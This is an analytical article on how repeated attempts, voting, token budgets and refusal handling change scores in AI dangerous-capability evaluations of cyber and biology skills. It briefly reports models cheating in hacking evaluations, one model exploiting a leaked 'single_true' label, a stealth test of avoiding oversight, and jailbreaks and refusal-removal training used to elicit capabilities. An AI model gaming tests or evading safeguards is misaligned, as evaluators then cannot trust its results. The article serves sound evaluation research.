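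In one task, the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent can't see its score and so could not know which of its runs to keep. Google DeepMind therefore used the average score instead of the maximum. It is sensible to use the maximum only when the agent can tell which run was best. That rule would also support counting any success on a capture-the-flag challenge, where the flag confirms that the attack worked. Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and on one of the best-of-16 tasks, but its overall score remained far below the alert threshold.

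Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro 50 attempts at each test of stealth (the ability to avoid oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances). The model solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational awareness challenges. Google DeepMind did not say how many of the 50 attempts had to succeed for a challenge to count as solved. For multiple-choice biology and chemistry questions, it repeated each question with the answers in a different order and reported the share of all responses that were correct. Like Meta, it counted a hacking challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and averaged results across attempts for biology.

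### The UK institute's averages and completions

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested o1 under its earlier name, AI Safety Institute, has also used both kinds of count. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) describes pass@k as the main statistic in the institute's pre-deployment tests. Staff ran nine models ten times on each of 71 hacking tasks. The newest models from two developers each solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

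The transcripts also showed that one model refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts, often by submitting a refusal in place of a flag. If a model refuses 30% of the time at random and would otherwise succeed in half its attempts, its average success rate drops to 35%, but its chance of at least one success in ten attempts falls only from 99.9% to 98.7%. Counting any success therefore protects a capability test against occasional refusals, unless the model refuses the same tasks every time.

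By April 2026, AISI was reporting average success rates over five runs per task. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on AISI's expert tasks and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

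All four percentages fit a set of 21 tasks with five runs each. In that case, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 75 of 105 runs, three more than Mythos Preview. Each score would have a standard error of about four to ten percentage points, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. A few weeks earlier, AISI had reported a score of 73% for Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, so Mythos Preview's two scores differ by more than the two models' scores do.

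AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The seven unsuccessful attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6's overall average of 16. A headline about the first completion would leave out that most attempts failed, on average just past the middle of the range.

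In AISI's first report on GPT-5.5, the model completed the range in two of ten attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, gives the figure as three of ten and doesn't explain the change. The post also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts.

Ten attempts per model are too few to measure differences in success rate well. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally capable and had nine successes between them in ten attempts each, the split would be six to three or more uneven about 37% of the time. The results on "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, are better evidence of improvement. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts, and no model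 had completed it before.

Like OpenAI's cyber range, AISI's ranges have no active defenders, and a model pays no penalty for setting off alerts.

### Tokens per attempt

AISI publishes a token budget along with the number of runs.

| Test | Runs per task | Token budget per run |
|---|---|---|
| Easier capture-the-flag tasks | 10 for older models, 5 for newer ones | 2.5 million |
| Practitioner and expert tasks | 5 | 50 million |
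| The Last Ones (newest models) | 10 | 100 million |

The token budget for each attempt can matter more than the number of attempts. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but only the longer attempt could have finished. Restarting worked well for METR's research agents in 2024, but it cannot help when every run is too short for the task.

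*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on seven models, reports that each doubling of the token budget improved performance on the ranges by about the same amount, with no plateau observed. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, however, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work.

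AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with Irregular, warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. An attacker could instead use those 50 million tokens for 25 short attempts. If each short attempt has a 5% chance of success on every task, 25 attempts would solve about 72% of the tasks at least once, compared with the 30% that one long attempt might solve. If the model always solves the same 5% of tasks and never solves the rest, 25 short attempts would still solve only 5%. The average success rate does not show which case applies, as with Anthropic's CyberGym score.

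AISI still caps models at 2.5 million tokens when estimating how quickly they improve. It calculates a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon for the newest models. The cap makes models comparable over time, but AISI acknowledges that it understates what they can do. Raising it to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon of the best models from about two hours to 14.

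The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's July 2026 estimate that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones could depend on the budget too.

AISI has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running tasks whose results are still uncertain and stops running those with precise or stable estimates. This saves compute, but it makes a count of tasks solved at least once harder to interpret, because some tasks get more attempts than others. AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, which would inflate such a count more than it would inflate an average success rate.

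### Irregular's paired results

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives both average success rates and counts of tasks solved at least once. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of runs on average and solved nine scenarios at least once. The unsolved scenario adds nothing to the average, so the success rate on the other nine was about 66%. Someone who saw only "nine out of ten" might expect one run in ten to fail, but about four in ten did.

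GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27% on the same benchmark. Irregular did not publish how many scenarios Sol solved at least once, but it said that Astra solved one that no OpenAI model had solved before. One new scenario out of ten can add at most ten points to the average, so at least 22 of the 32 points that Astra gained must have come from succeeding more often on scenarios that some OpenAI model could already solve. A count of solved scenarios would not have shown most of the improvement.

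On Irregular's 22 shorter "atomic" challenges, Astra solved 20 at least once. The averages by type of challenge show where it struggled.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra succeeded on every run of the other two types, so both unsolved challenges must involve evasion. Its success rate at evasion was about one in two, hardly changed from Sol's, so Irregular's overall count of 20 out of 22 (91%) makes Astra look better at evasion than it was. A second try is also hardest to get in evasion, because a failure may alert the defenders.

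In Irregular's third test, FrontierCyber, models try to attack real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular did not state how many runs the models had on any of the three tests, or whether one success was enough to count a FrontierCyber challenge as solved. Astra might therefore usually succeed on those 86 challenges, or it might have succeeded once on each after many failures.

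### Cost per success

Irregular has proposed another measure, cost per success, which also appears in its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card. It is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. If ten runs cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $50.

The cost per success depends on the budget for each run. With a very small budget, almost every run fails, so each success is expensive. A larger budget lowers the cost per success at first, but beyond some point the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. Suppose raising the average cost of a run from $2 to $6 increases the success rate from 2% to 20%, and raising it to $10 increases the rate to 25%. The cost per success falls from $100 to $30, then rises to $40. An attacker who wanted the cheapest break-in would choose the $6 runs, while a tester who wanted the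 highest success rate would choose the $10 runs. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success fell and then rose in this way on their difficult challenges.

The average run at AISI's limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60. Irregular's runs cost from less than $1 on easier challenges to nearly $100 on some of the hardest. At $10 per run, a challenge that a model solves once in 75 attempts costs $750 per success, which many criminals could afford.

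The next table compares the three measures for four invented models that attempt ten scenarios ten times each.

| Model | Cost per run | Average success rate | Solved at least once | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: nine scenarios, one success on each | $10 | 9% | 9 of 10 | $111 |
| B: nine scenarios, 59 successes in total | $10 | 59% | 9 of 10 | $17 |
| C: six scenarios, success every time | $10 | 60% | 6 of 10 | $17 |
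| D: like C, but with more expensive runs | $50 | 60% | 6 of 10 | $83 |

A and B look equal if we count the scenarios each solved at least once, although B succeeds more than six times as often. B can attack three more kinds of target than C, but the two look equal on average success rate. C and D differ only in cost. When every run costs the same, cost per success is the cost of a run divided by the average success rate, so it adds nothing to the average when comparing A, B and C.

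A pooled cost can also mislead. Model C's $17 doesn't apply to the four scenarios it never solved, where spending more on the same kind of run may achieve nothing. The cost per success is undefined for a challenge with no successes, and one success gives only a rough estimate. If runs cost $10 each and one of ten succeeds, the estimate is $100, but the 95% interval for the success rate implies a cost between about $22 and $4,000.

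Irregular also reported that Astra's successful runs cost substantially less than Sol's at the same price per token. This comparison excludes failed runs, so it doesn't show each model's total cost per success.

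## Scoring repeated answers on multiple-choice tests

On a question with four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. Ten independent guesses are all wrong about 6% of the time (0.75^10), so a model that guesses on every question scores about 94% on pass@10. A second model that always answers half the questions correctly and guesses on the rest scores about 97%. On single tries the two models score 25% and 62.5%, so pass@10 shrinks the gap between them from 37.5 points to less than three.

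Guessing correctly is harder when the model must mark every true statement and no false ones, as on the virology questions that OpenAI uses. The model can mark or leave each statement, so a question with four statements has 16 possible answers and one with ten has 1,024.

| Answer format | Right by guessing once | Right at least once in ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 25% | 94% |
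| Exact set, four statements | 6% | 48% |
| Exact set, ten statements | 0.1% | 1% |

This protection weakens when a model can answer part of the question reliably. If it gets eight of ten statements right every time and guesses the other two, it has a one-in-four chance on each try, and its pass@10 is back at 94%.

OpenAI scored its protein-binding test at pass@4, with a threshold of 30%. A model that named one of the five candidate proteins at random would score 20% with one try and 59% with four. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, probably because the models didn't know that exactly one protein binds and so often named several or none. OpenAI later found that some interim versions of a model had inferred that only one binds from a label in the test software that contained "single_true". With that hint and four tries, a model could have passed the threshold by luck. OpenAI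 retired the test partly because of this leak.

### Taking the most common answer

Consensus@k grades only the most common of k answers, so a model that guesses blindly among four options still scores 25% on average, however many times it answers.

The next table shows how voting affects the result on a question where the model sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes a particular wrong answer. Ties are broken at random.

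| Chance of being right on one try | Pass@10 | Consensus@10 | Consensus@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | almost 100% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 60% | almost 100% | 73% | 87% |
| 40% | 99% | 27% | 13% |
| 20% | 89% | 2% | almost 0% |

Voting raises the score on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on the others, and both effects grow with more votes. It also reduces noise, because a question the model answers correctly 80% of the time is no longer marked wrong in one run out of five.

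The effect on a whole benchmark depends on how the successes are spread across questions. Suppose one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, while another has an 80% chance on half of them and a 40% chance on the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 60%, but on consensus@32 the first scores 87% and the second 56%.

Voting helps more when the wrong answers differ, as they can when the model has to select every correct statement from a list and no others. A model that judges each of ten statements correctly 90% of the time, with errors that vary from run to run, gets the full set right in 35% of runs. No single wrong set comes up in more than about 4% of runs, so the right set would almost always get the most votes across 32 runs.

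Real models' mistakes may not vary that much. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. Adding votes did not improve the score, and they concluded that voting was not an effective way to bring out more of the model's ability. Either the model kept giving the same answers, or gains from voting on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

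### Which counts OpenAI has stated

GPT-4o scored 69% at consensus@10 on a tacit knowledge set that OpenAI built with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The current version of the set has 60 questions with four options each. For o1, four months after GPT-4o, OpenAI wrote only that it had measured "multiple choice question accuracy".

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini used consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology questions and pass@12 for capture-the-flag challenges. Using both in one card is reasonable because finding the flag confirms that an attempt succeeded, while nothing comparable confirms that a biology answer is correct. But the two scores are not comparable, because a model with a 20% chance of success on every task would score 93% on pass@12 and could score close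 to zero on consensus@32.

The Future of Life Institute also lists pass@5 for Anthropic's long-form virology test, where a lucky guess is unlikely.

The text of OpenAI's later cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra gives no attempt count for the multiple-choice biology questions, although the GPT-5.2 card gives one for hacking. Astra's scores are some evidence of how its answers were counted. It scored 63.33% on the tacit knowledge set, which is 38 of 60 questions. That fits one counted answer per question, from either a single run or a vote, although an average over several runs could also equal a whole number of questions. Its score of 55.78% on the 322 virology questions is probably an average, because it would equal 179.6 questions. Five is the smallest number of runs per question that fits both this score and the version adjusted for refusals.

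SecureBio, the nonprofit that supplied the virology questions, tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on them in April 2026 and reported an average score of 52.0% over at least ten runs.

### The experts' scores have a count too

OpenAI compares its models with human experts, and the experts' score also depends on how many answers go into it. On the tacit knowledge set it has published three human scores:

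| Human score | What it represents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | A typical expert working alone | 57% |
| 80th percentile | An expert who does better than four-fifths of the group | 63% |
| Consensus | The most common expert answer to each question | 80% |

The consensus score is calculated like consensus@k, but with k people instead of k runs. OpenAI doesn't say how many experts answered each question. GPT-4o's 69% is above the first two scores and below the third. In the o1 card, OpenAI reported that all the models it tested beat the median expert but none beat the consensus. OpenAI now uses the 80% consensus score as its indicative threshold.

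A model's consensus score is best compared with the experts' consensus score, and its single-try score with a single expert's. Even then, the comparison is imperfect because experts know different things and can fill gaps in each other's knowledge, whereas repeated runs of one model draw on the same knowledge. Pooling the experts' answers raised the score from 57% for the median expert to 80%. The lack of varied knowledge between runs may be why Wallace and colleagues gained nothing from voting. A pass@10 score should be compared with the share of questions that at least one of ten experts got right, which would probably be far above 80%.

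OpenAI has sometimes labelled these baselines inconsistently. On ProtocolQA, a set of 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it described 54% as the experts' consensus score in the GPT-5.2 card and as their 80th-percentile score in the Astra card. The two scores could be equal, but they differ by 17 points on the tacit knowledge set. OpenAI also called the virologists' 22.1% a median in the GPT-5.2 card and a mean in the Astra card.

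The mean is probably correct. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, quote the benchmark's creators as saying that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas. A single virologist answering questions from every sub-area, as a model has to, would probably score lower.

### One answer or the full set

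In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o1 scored 59% on virology troubleshooting questions. Three months later, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reported a score of 62% for a version of its web research model without the final safety training. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer and more capable model, scored 55.78% in September 2026.

The apparent decline comes from the answer format. The first two models had to select a single answer, while Astra had to mark the full set of true statements. The set of questions also changed, from 350 to 322. The human scores show how much harder the newer format is:

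| Model | Format | Model's score | Average human score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | Single answer | 59% | 40% | 1.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Full set | 55.78% | 22.1% | 2.5 |

So Astra did much better than o1 relative to people. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the same people may not have taken both versions and the ratio cannot keep growing as scores approach 100%.

Exact-set scoring is difficult partly because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that judges each statement correctly 90% of the time gets all four statements right in 66% of runs and all ten in 35%. If it improves to 95%, those figures rise to 81% and 60%, so a small gain in knowledge can produce a large jump in the score. An exact-set score of 35% may therefore come from a model that judges most statements correctly, and a user who needs only one of those facts could find it more helpful than its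 score suggests.

### Counting refusals

OpenAI trains its models to decline some biology questions, and a refusal normally earns no marks. To avoid underestimating what a model knows, OpenAI also publishes a refusal-adjusted score that counts refusals as successes. Its adjustment also covers "safe completions", replies that avoid the dangerous part of a question. On the tacit knowledge set, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90.00%, a difference of 16 questions. Assuming that the other 44 questions received ordinary answers, the same results can produce four different scores:

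| Treatment of the 16 refused questions | Correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 38 of 60 | 63% |
| Replace them with blind guesses | 42 of 60 | 70% |
| Leave them out | 38 of 44 | 86% |
| Count them as right | 54 of 60 | 90% |

The 80% threshold is 48 correct answers, so Astra would reach it if it could correctly answer at least ten of the 16 questions it refused. That seems likely given how well it did on the others, unless the refused questions were the hardest.

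OpenAI describes the adjusted score as a conservative upper bound. However, the score rises when a model becomes more cautious, even if it has learned nothing new, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and attributed some very large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to safety training.

SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its scores. This avoids giving credit for answers nobody has seen, but the remaining questions may not be typical of the test. On SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 scored higher than the pre-release GPT-5.5, which refused almost nothing. But SecureBio points out that Opus 4 had refused more than 90% of the test.

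These methods also produce different virology scores for Astra. OpenAI reported 55.78% before adjustment and 63.11% after. Leaving the refusals out of OpenAI's results would give about 60%. SecureBio left refusals out and scored a pre-release version at 57.8%. To compare Astra with another model, a reader needs to know which method produced the other model's score.

Refusal adjustment and extra attempts both raise a model's score, but they correct for different things. OpenAI's adjustment counts a refusal as a correct answer, while ten more tries will not help if the model refuses every time. The adjustment doesn't change the score for a wrong answer, but ten tries at a four-option question will probably include a correct guess. Using pass@10 to get around refusals would therefore also reward guessing.

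A tester can choose to retry a question only when the model refuses to answer. When other companies' models refused long-form biology questions, Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and rejection sampling, which means discarding unwanted outputs and drawing new ones. If the tester scores the first real answer, the retries don't give the model extra chances to answer correctly.

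Refusals also complicate voting. Suppose a model refuses a question in 20 of 32 runs and gives the right answer in the other 12. If refusals count as votes, refusal is the most common response and the model gets no credit. If the tester removes refusals before counting, all the remaining votes are for the right answer and the model gets credit. A consensus score on sensitive questions is hard to interpret without knowing which rule the tester used.

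Testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse avoids most of these problems. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, and its refusal rate fell close to zero. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it always refused, while a non-refusing version also trained on biology scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%. OpenAI uses such helpful-only models for some of its tests of the Critical level in biology, but for the tacit knowledge set it published the safety-trained model's raw and adjusted scores.

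Even identifying a refusal can be difficult. On one protein-design task, SecureBio found a refusal statement in every GPT-5.5 run, but the model earned marks because it then described an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request. SecureBio's corrected score excludes these runs, although a user would have received the useful parts of the answers.

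## Converting a score from one attempt count to another

For a single task, the success probability p determines every score, so pass@1 converts exactly into pass@12. A benchmark score is an average over many tasks and doesn't show how much p varies between them, so one benchmark score limits what the others can be but doesn't determine them.

### What an average allows

If a model's tries are independent, its scores must satisfy

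pass@1 ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k

The lower limit holds because extra tries can't reduce the chance of at least one success. A model's score equals this limit if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, because extra tries then change nothing. The upper limit applies when every task is equally hard, because extra tries help most when successes are spread evenly across tasks. For example, a model that solves each of two tasks with probability 0.5 has a pass@2 of 75%, while one with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a pass@2 of 59%.

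Pass^k is at most pass@1 and at least pass@1 to the power of k. The next table shows four invented models that all have a pass@1 of 50%.

| Success probability across tasks | pass@12 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 50% |
| Mostly close to 0% or 100% | 62% | 39% |
| Every value from 0% to 100% equally common | 92% | 11% |
| 50% on every task | 99.98% | 0.4% |

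Real models differ in this way too. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gave agents eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, a Gemini model solved 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times. A Claude Opus model solved 17 at least once and six all eight times. Gemini therefore leads on pass@8 (76% to 68%), while Opus leads on pass^8 (24% to 0%).

Converting in the other direction gives an equally wide range. This table shows which values of pass@1 are compatible with a published pass@12.

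| Published pass@12 | Lowest possible pass@1 | Highest possible pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2.6% | 27% |
| 50% | 5.6% | 50% |
| 76% | 11% | 76% |
| 95% | 22% | 95% |

The first and third rows are OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, assuming both are pass@12. Their ranges of possible single-try success rates overlap between 11% and 27%. The scores alone therefore don't rule out that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newer model, has a lower success rate per try than GPT-5, though this is unlikely. It could happen if GPT-5 always solved the same quarter of the challenges and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a small chance of solving almost any challenge on each try.

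Conversion is much more precise when the two attempt counts are close. If a model fails to solve a share f of tasks in j tries, the share it fails to solve in a larger number of tries, k, is between f^(k/j) and f. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) derives this rule and combines it with a confidence interval for f. The AI safety institutes' pass@10 of 45% for o1 on Cybench corresponds to a pass@12 between 45% and 51%, which is close enough for most comparisons. For pass@30, the range is 45% to 83%.

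A second score narrows the range. Each extra try removes some fraction of the remaining failures, and that fraction can only stay the same or shrink, because the easier tasks are solved first. The institutes also published a pass@1 of 35% for o1, so nine extra tries reduced the failures from 65% to 55%, or by about 1.8% of the remainder per try. At that rate, o1 would reach at most 62% at 30 tries, which lowers the upper end of the range from 83% to 62%.

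These limits apply to expected scores. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, chance alone can push a measured score several points outside them.

### A published pair on SRE-Bench

OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gives both counts for the reverse-engineering test SRE-Bench, and the results show how far below the upper limit a real model can score. The last column shows what pass@4 would be if every task were equally hard.

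| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@4 with equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 96.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |

The benchmark has 262 tasks, so Sol solved 180 of them within four tries and left 82 unsolved. If the tasks had all been equally hard, it would have left about ten unsolved. If both scores come from the same runs, Sol succeeded on about 81% of its tries at the tasks it solved at least once, and Astra on about 89%. Astra's lead therefore comes mainly from tasks Sol never solved, and partly from greater reliability on the rest.

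The difficulty may be uneven partly because the 262 tasks come from only 19 programs. According to OpenAI, the tasks cover several programming languages, compilation settings and techniques for protecting software from inspection. A model that can't analyze one program may fail every version of it. Each program has about 14 tasks on average, so Sol's 82 failures equal the number of tasks from about six programs.

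The system card's definition of pass@4, the "maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials", is ambiguous, but the evidence supports the usual definition, in which a task counts as solved if any of four tries solves it. The launch post uses the phrase "within four attempts", which fits that definition. The other possible reading is that OpenAI ran the whole benchmark four times and reported the best total. Sol's total would vary between runs by a standard deviation of at most three percentage points, so the best of four would be around 59%, which does not match the reported score.

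Even a wide range can be enough to rank two models. The launch post gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 12.5% on SRE-Bench, in the same row as the other two models' pass@1 scores. Its pass@4 must then be between 12.5% and 41%, well below Sol's 68.7%, so Sol ranks higher on either count.

### Forecasting tries that nobody ran

The standard estimator works only when k is no larger than the number of runs per task. A tester who has done 16 runs per task may still want to estimate the score for 1,000 attempts, because a determined attacker, or many separate attackers combined, could make that many. That estimate requires an assumption about how the score changes as k grows.

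*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) has the best public data for testing such assumptions. It reports results from 10,000 samples per problem for several open-weight models on mathematics and programming problems. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. If the problems had all been equally difficult for the model, it would have solved about 86% with 10,000 samples. Pythia models solved none of these problems in 10,000 samples, although Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% with one sample to 57% with 10,000 on mathematics problems.

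Brown and colleagues found that many of their curves fit the formula

pass@k ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are negative numbers estimated from the data. As pass@k approaches 100%, the formula makes the share of unsolved tasks shrink by the same factor each time the number of tries doubles. The formula fits Sol's two SRE-Bench scores with a = −0.58 and b = −0.32, and it predicts a pass@12 of about 77%. Brown and colleagues warn that some curves follow it poorly, most strikingly on a set of formal proofs.

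This pattern, known as a power law, is puzzling at first because the failure rate on any one task falls much faster. A model with a 10% chance per try fails ten times in a row 35% of the time, but 100 times in a row only 0.003% of the time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this fast decline on each individual task they checked, across 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that attackers had tried to get past models' safeguards.

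Schaeffer and colleagues traced the slower overall decline to a small number of very hard tasks. After the easy tasks are solved, the remaining ones have a tiny success probability p and take many attempts to solve. They proved that the overall curve follows a power law with exponent −b only if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). They explained that attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law because every request got through within the sampling budget, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the curve.

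Forecasts of pass@k for large k depend mostly on the tasks that a short test measures least well. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a task on each try, it will usually fail all 16 runs of a short test, just as it would on an impossible task. Over 1,000 tries, it has a 63% chance of solving the task at least once, but no chance of solving the impossible one.

### Fitting the spread of success probabilities

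A tester can also estimate how p is distributed across tasks and calculate pass@k from that distribution, instead of extending the curve directly. A common choice is the beta distribution, whose two parameters set the average and spread of p. The two middle rows in the table of invented models use beta distributions. If p follows a beta distribution, the number of successes in a fixed number of runs follows a beta-binomial distribution, which software can fit to the recorded counts.

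A beta distribution that matches Sol's pass@1 and pass@4 gives a pass@12 of about 76%, almost the same as the power law, and a pass@100 of about 85%. The agreement at 12 tries is weak evidence for either method, because both assume a smooth spread of difficulty. If Sol can never solve the remaining 82 tasks, its score will stay at 68.7% however many tries it gets. If those tasks are all equally hard but possible, the score could be as high as 87% at 12 tries and almost 100% at 100.

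In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argue for the beta-binomial method over two older ones. The most common method fits a straight line to pass@k scores on logarithmic axes. But those scores all come from the same runs, so they are not independent measurements, and the curve may become straight only beyond the range the tester measured. In the paper's tests, such lines often predicted success rates above 100%. The other method, from Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the estimated probabilities into bins before fitting the distribution, and it consistently underestimated scores for large k.

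Kazdan and colleagues also changed how the tester divides a fixed number of runs among problems. Each run goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or, if there is a tie, to the tied problem with the fewest runs. Extra runs on a problem with p = 0.25 hardly affect a forecast for 1,000 tries, since the model will almost certainly solve it in that many. They used a small part of the available samples to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000, then compared the predictions with results from 10,000 samples per problem. Their forecasts were the most accurate across the models and datasets they tried, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'.

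One of the paper's simulations tested predictions of pass@1000 from only 256 runs across 64 problems. The paper's method was off by about a quarter of a percentage point, compared with 17 points for the binning method under uniform sampling. The simulation favoured the paper's method, though, because that method assumes the true probabilities follow a beta distribution, and they were drawn evenly from 0 to 1, which is a beta distribution.

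A benchmark with impossible tasks does not have that shape. Kazdan and colleagues simulated one in which the model had a 30% chance of solving each problem in one half and no chance in the other, so pass@k could never exceed 50%. With runs spread equally over all problems, the beta-binomial forecast was too high because it gave the impossible problems a small chance of success. Concentrating runs on the unsolved problems largely fixed this. Hazard benchmarks may well contain impossible tasks, either because the model lacks a skill or because the task is broken. Brown and colleagues found that one wrong answer key kept a model below 100% on grade-school mathematics no matter how many samples they drew.

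### How much a short test leaves open

A year later, Singh and Singh asked what the counts from n runs per task can establish without assuming a shape for the distribution of p. They proved that these counts determine pass@k for every k up to n, but generally not for larger k. Two different distributions of p can produce exactly the same results in 16 runs and different results in 1,000. Adding runs per task helps because it raises the largest k that the counts can determine, while adding tasks only makes the 16-run results more precise.

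They calculated the range of possible scores for four sets of results from Brown and colleagues' data. The table shows their failure rates converted to pass@1000.

| Model and problems | Measured pass@1000 | Possible range from 16 runs | Possible range from 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, competition mathematics | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, competition mathematics | 96.9% | 92.5% to almost 100% | 96.8% to 96.9% |
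| Llama-3-70B, grade-school mathematics | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, competitive programming | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 28.7% |

Sixty-four runs were nearly enough in all four cases, which is encouraging for testers who can run that many. However, the ranges assume an unlimited supply of similar tasks, which removes sampling noise from the 16-run and 64-run results. A real benchmark of about 130 tasks leaves much more uncertainty. The simple rule based on f, applied to 16 runs on the first row's problems, typically gives a 95% confidence interval from 58% to almost 100%. Singh and Singh call this deliberately cautious, since the rule uses only the share of tasks with no successes.

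Beta-binomial forecasts fitted to the results of 64 runs erred in both directions. For Llama-3-8B on competition mathematics, the forecast was that 8.7% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 tries, compared with an estimated 6.6%. On grade-school mathematics, the forecast was 0.001%, while the estimate was about 0.2%, roughly 200 times higher. Almost all of the remaining failures there came from a single hard problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000, and a smooth curve fitted to the other problems did not account for it.

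Whether that error matters depends on what the score is used to measure. As a pass@1000 score, the forecast was wrong by only 0.2 percentage points. But if "success" means that an attack gets past a model's safeguards, the unsolved share is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards still block after 1,000 tries. A developer relying on that share would care about a 200-fold error, although this one would make the safeguards look worse than they are.

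A score converted to another attempt count applies only to the model that was tested. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and neither predicts nor limits what the model could do after further training. Anthropic's 2023 rule relied on a prediction about a changed model, because it counted one success in ten as a pass on the grounds that developers could probably raise the rate. That prediction needs evidence from training experiments, since it can't be calculated from the ten tries.

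### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

Attackers can also vary their prompts instead of repeating one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a test of a few hundred prompts to predict how dangerous the worst of many thousands would be. For each prompt, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output. They ranked the prompts and fitted a straight line, on suitably transformed axes, to the ten highest probabilities. They then extended the line to forecast the highest probability among a larger set of prompts. They called this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that statisticians use to model extreme events such as floods.

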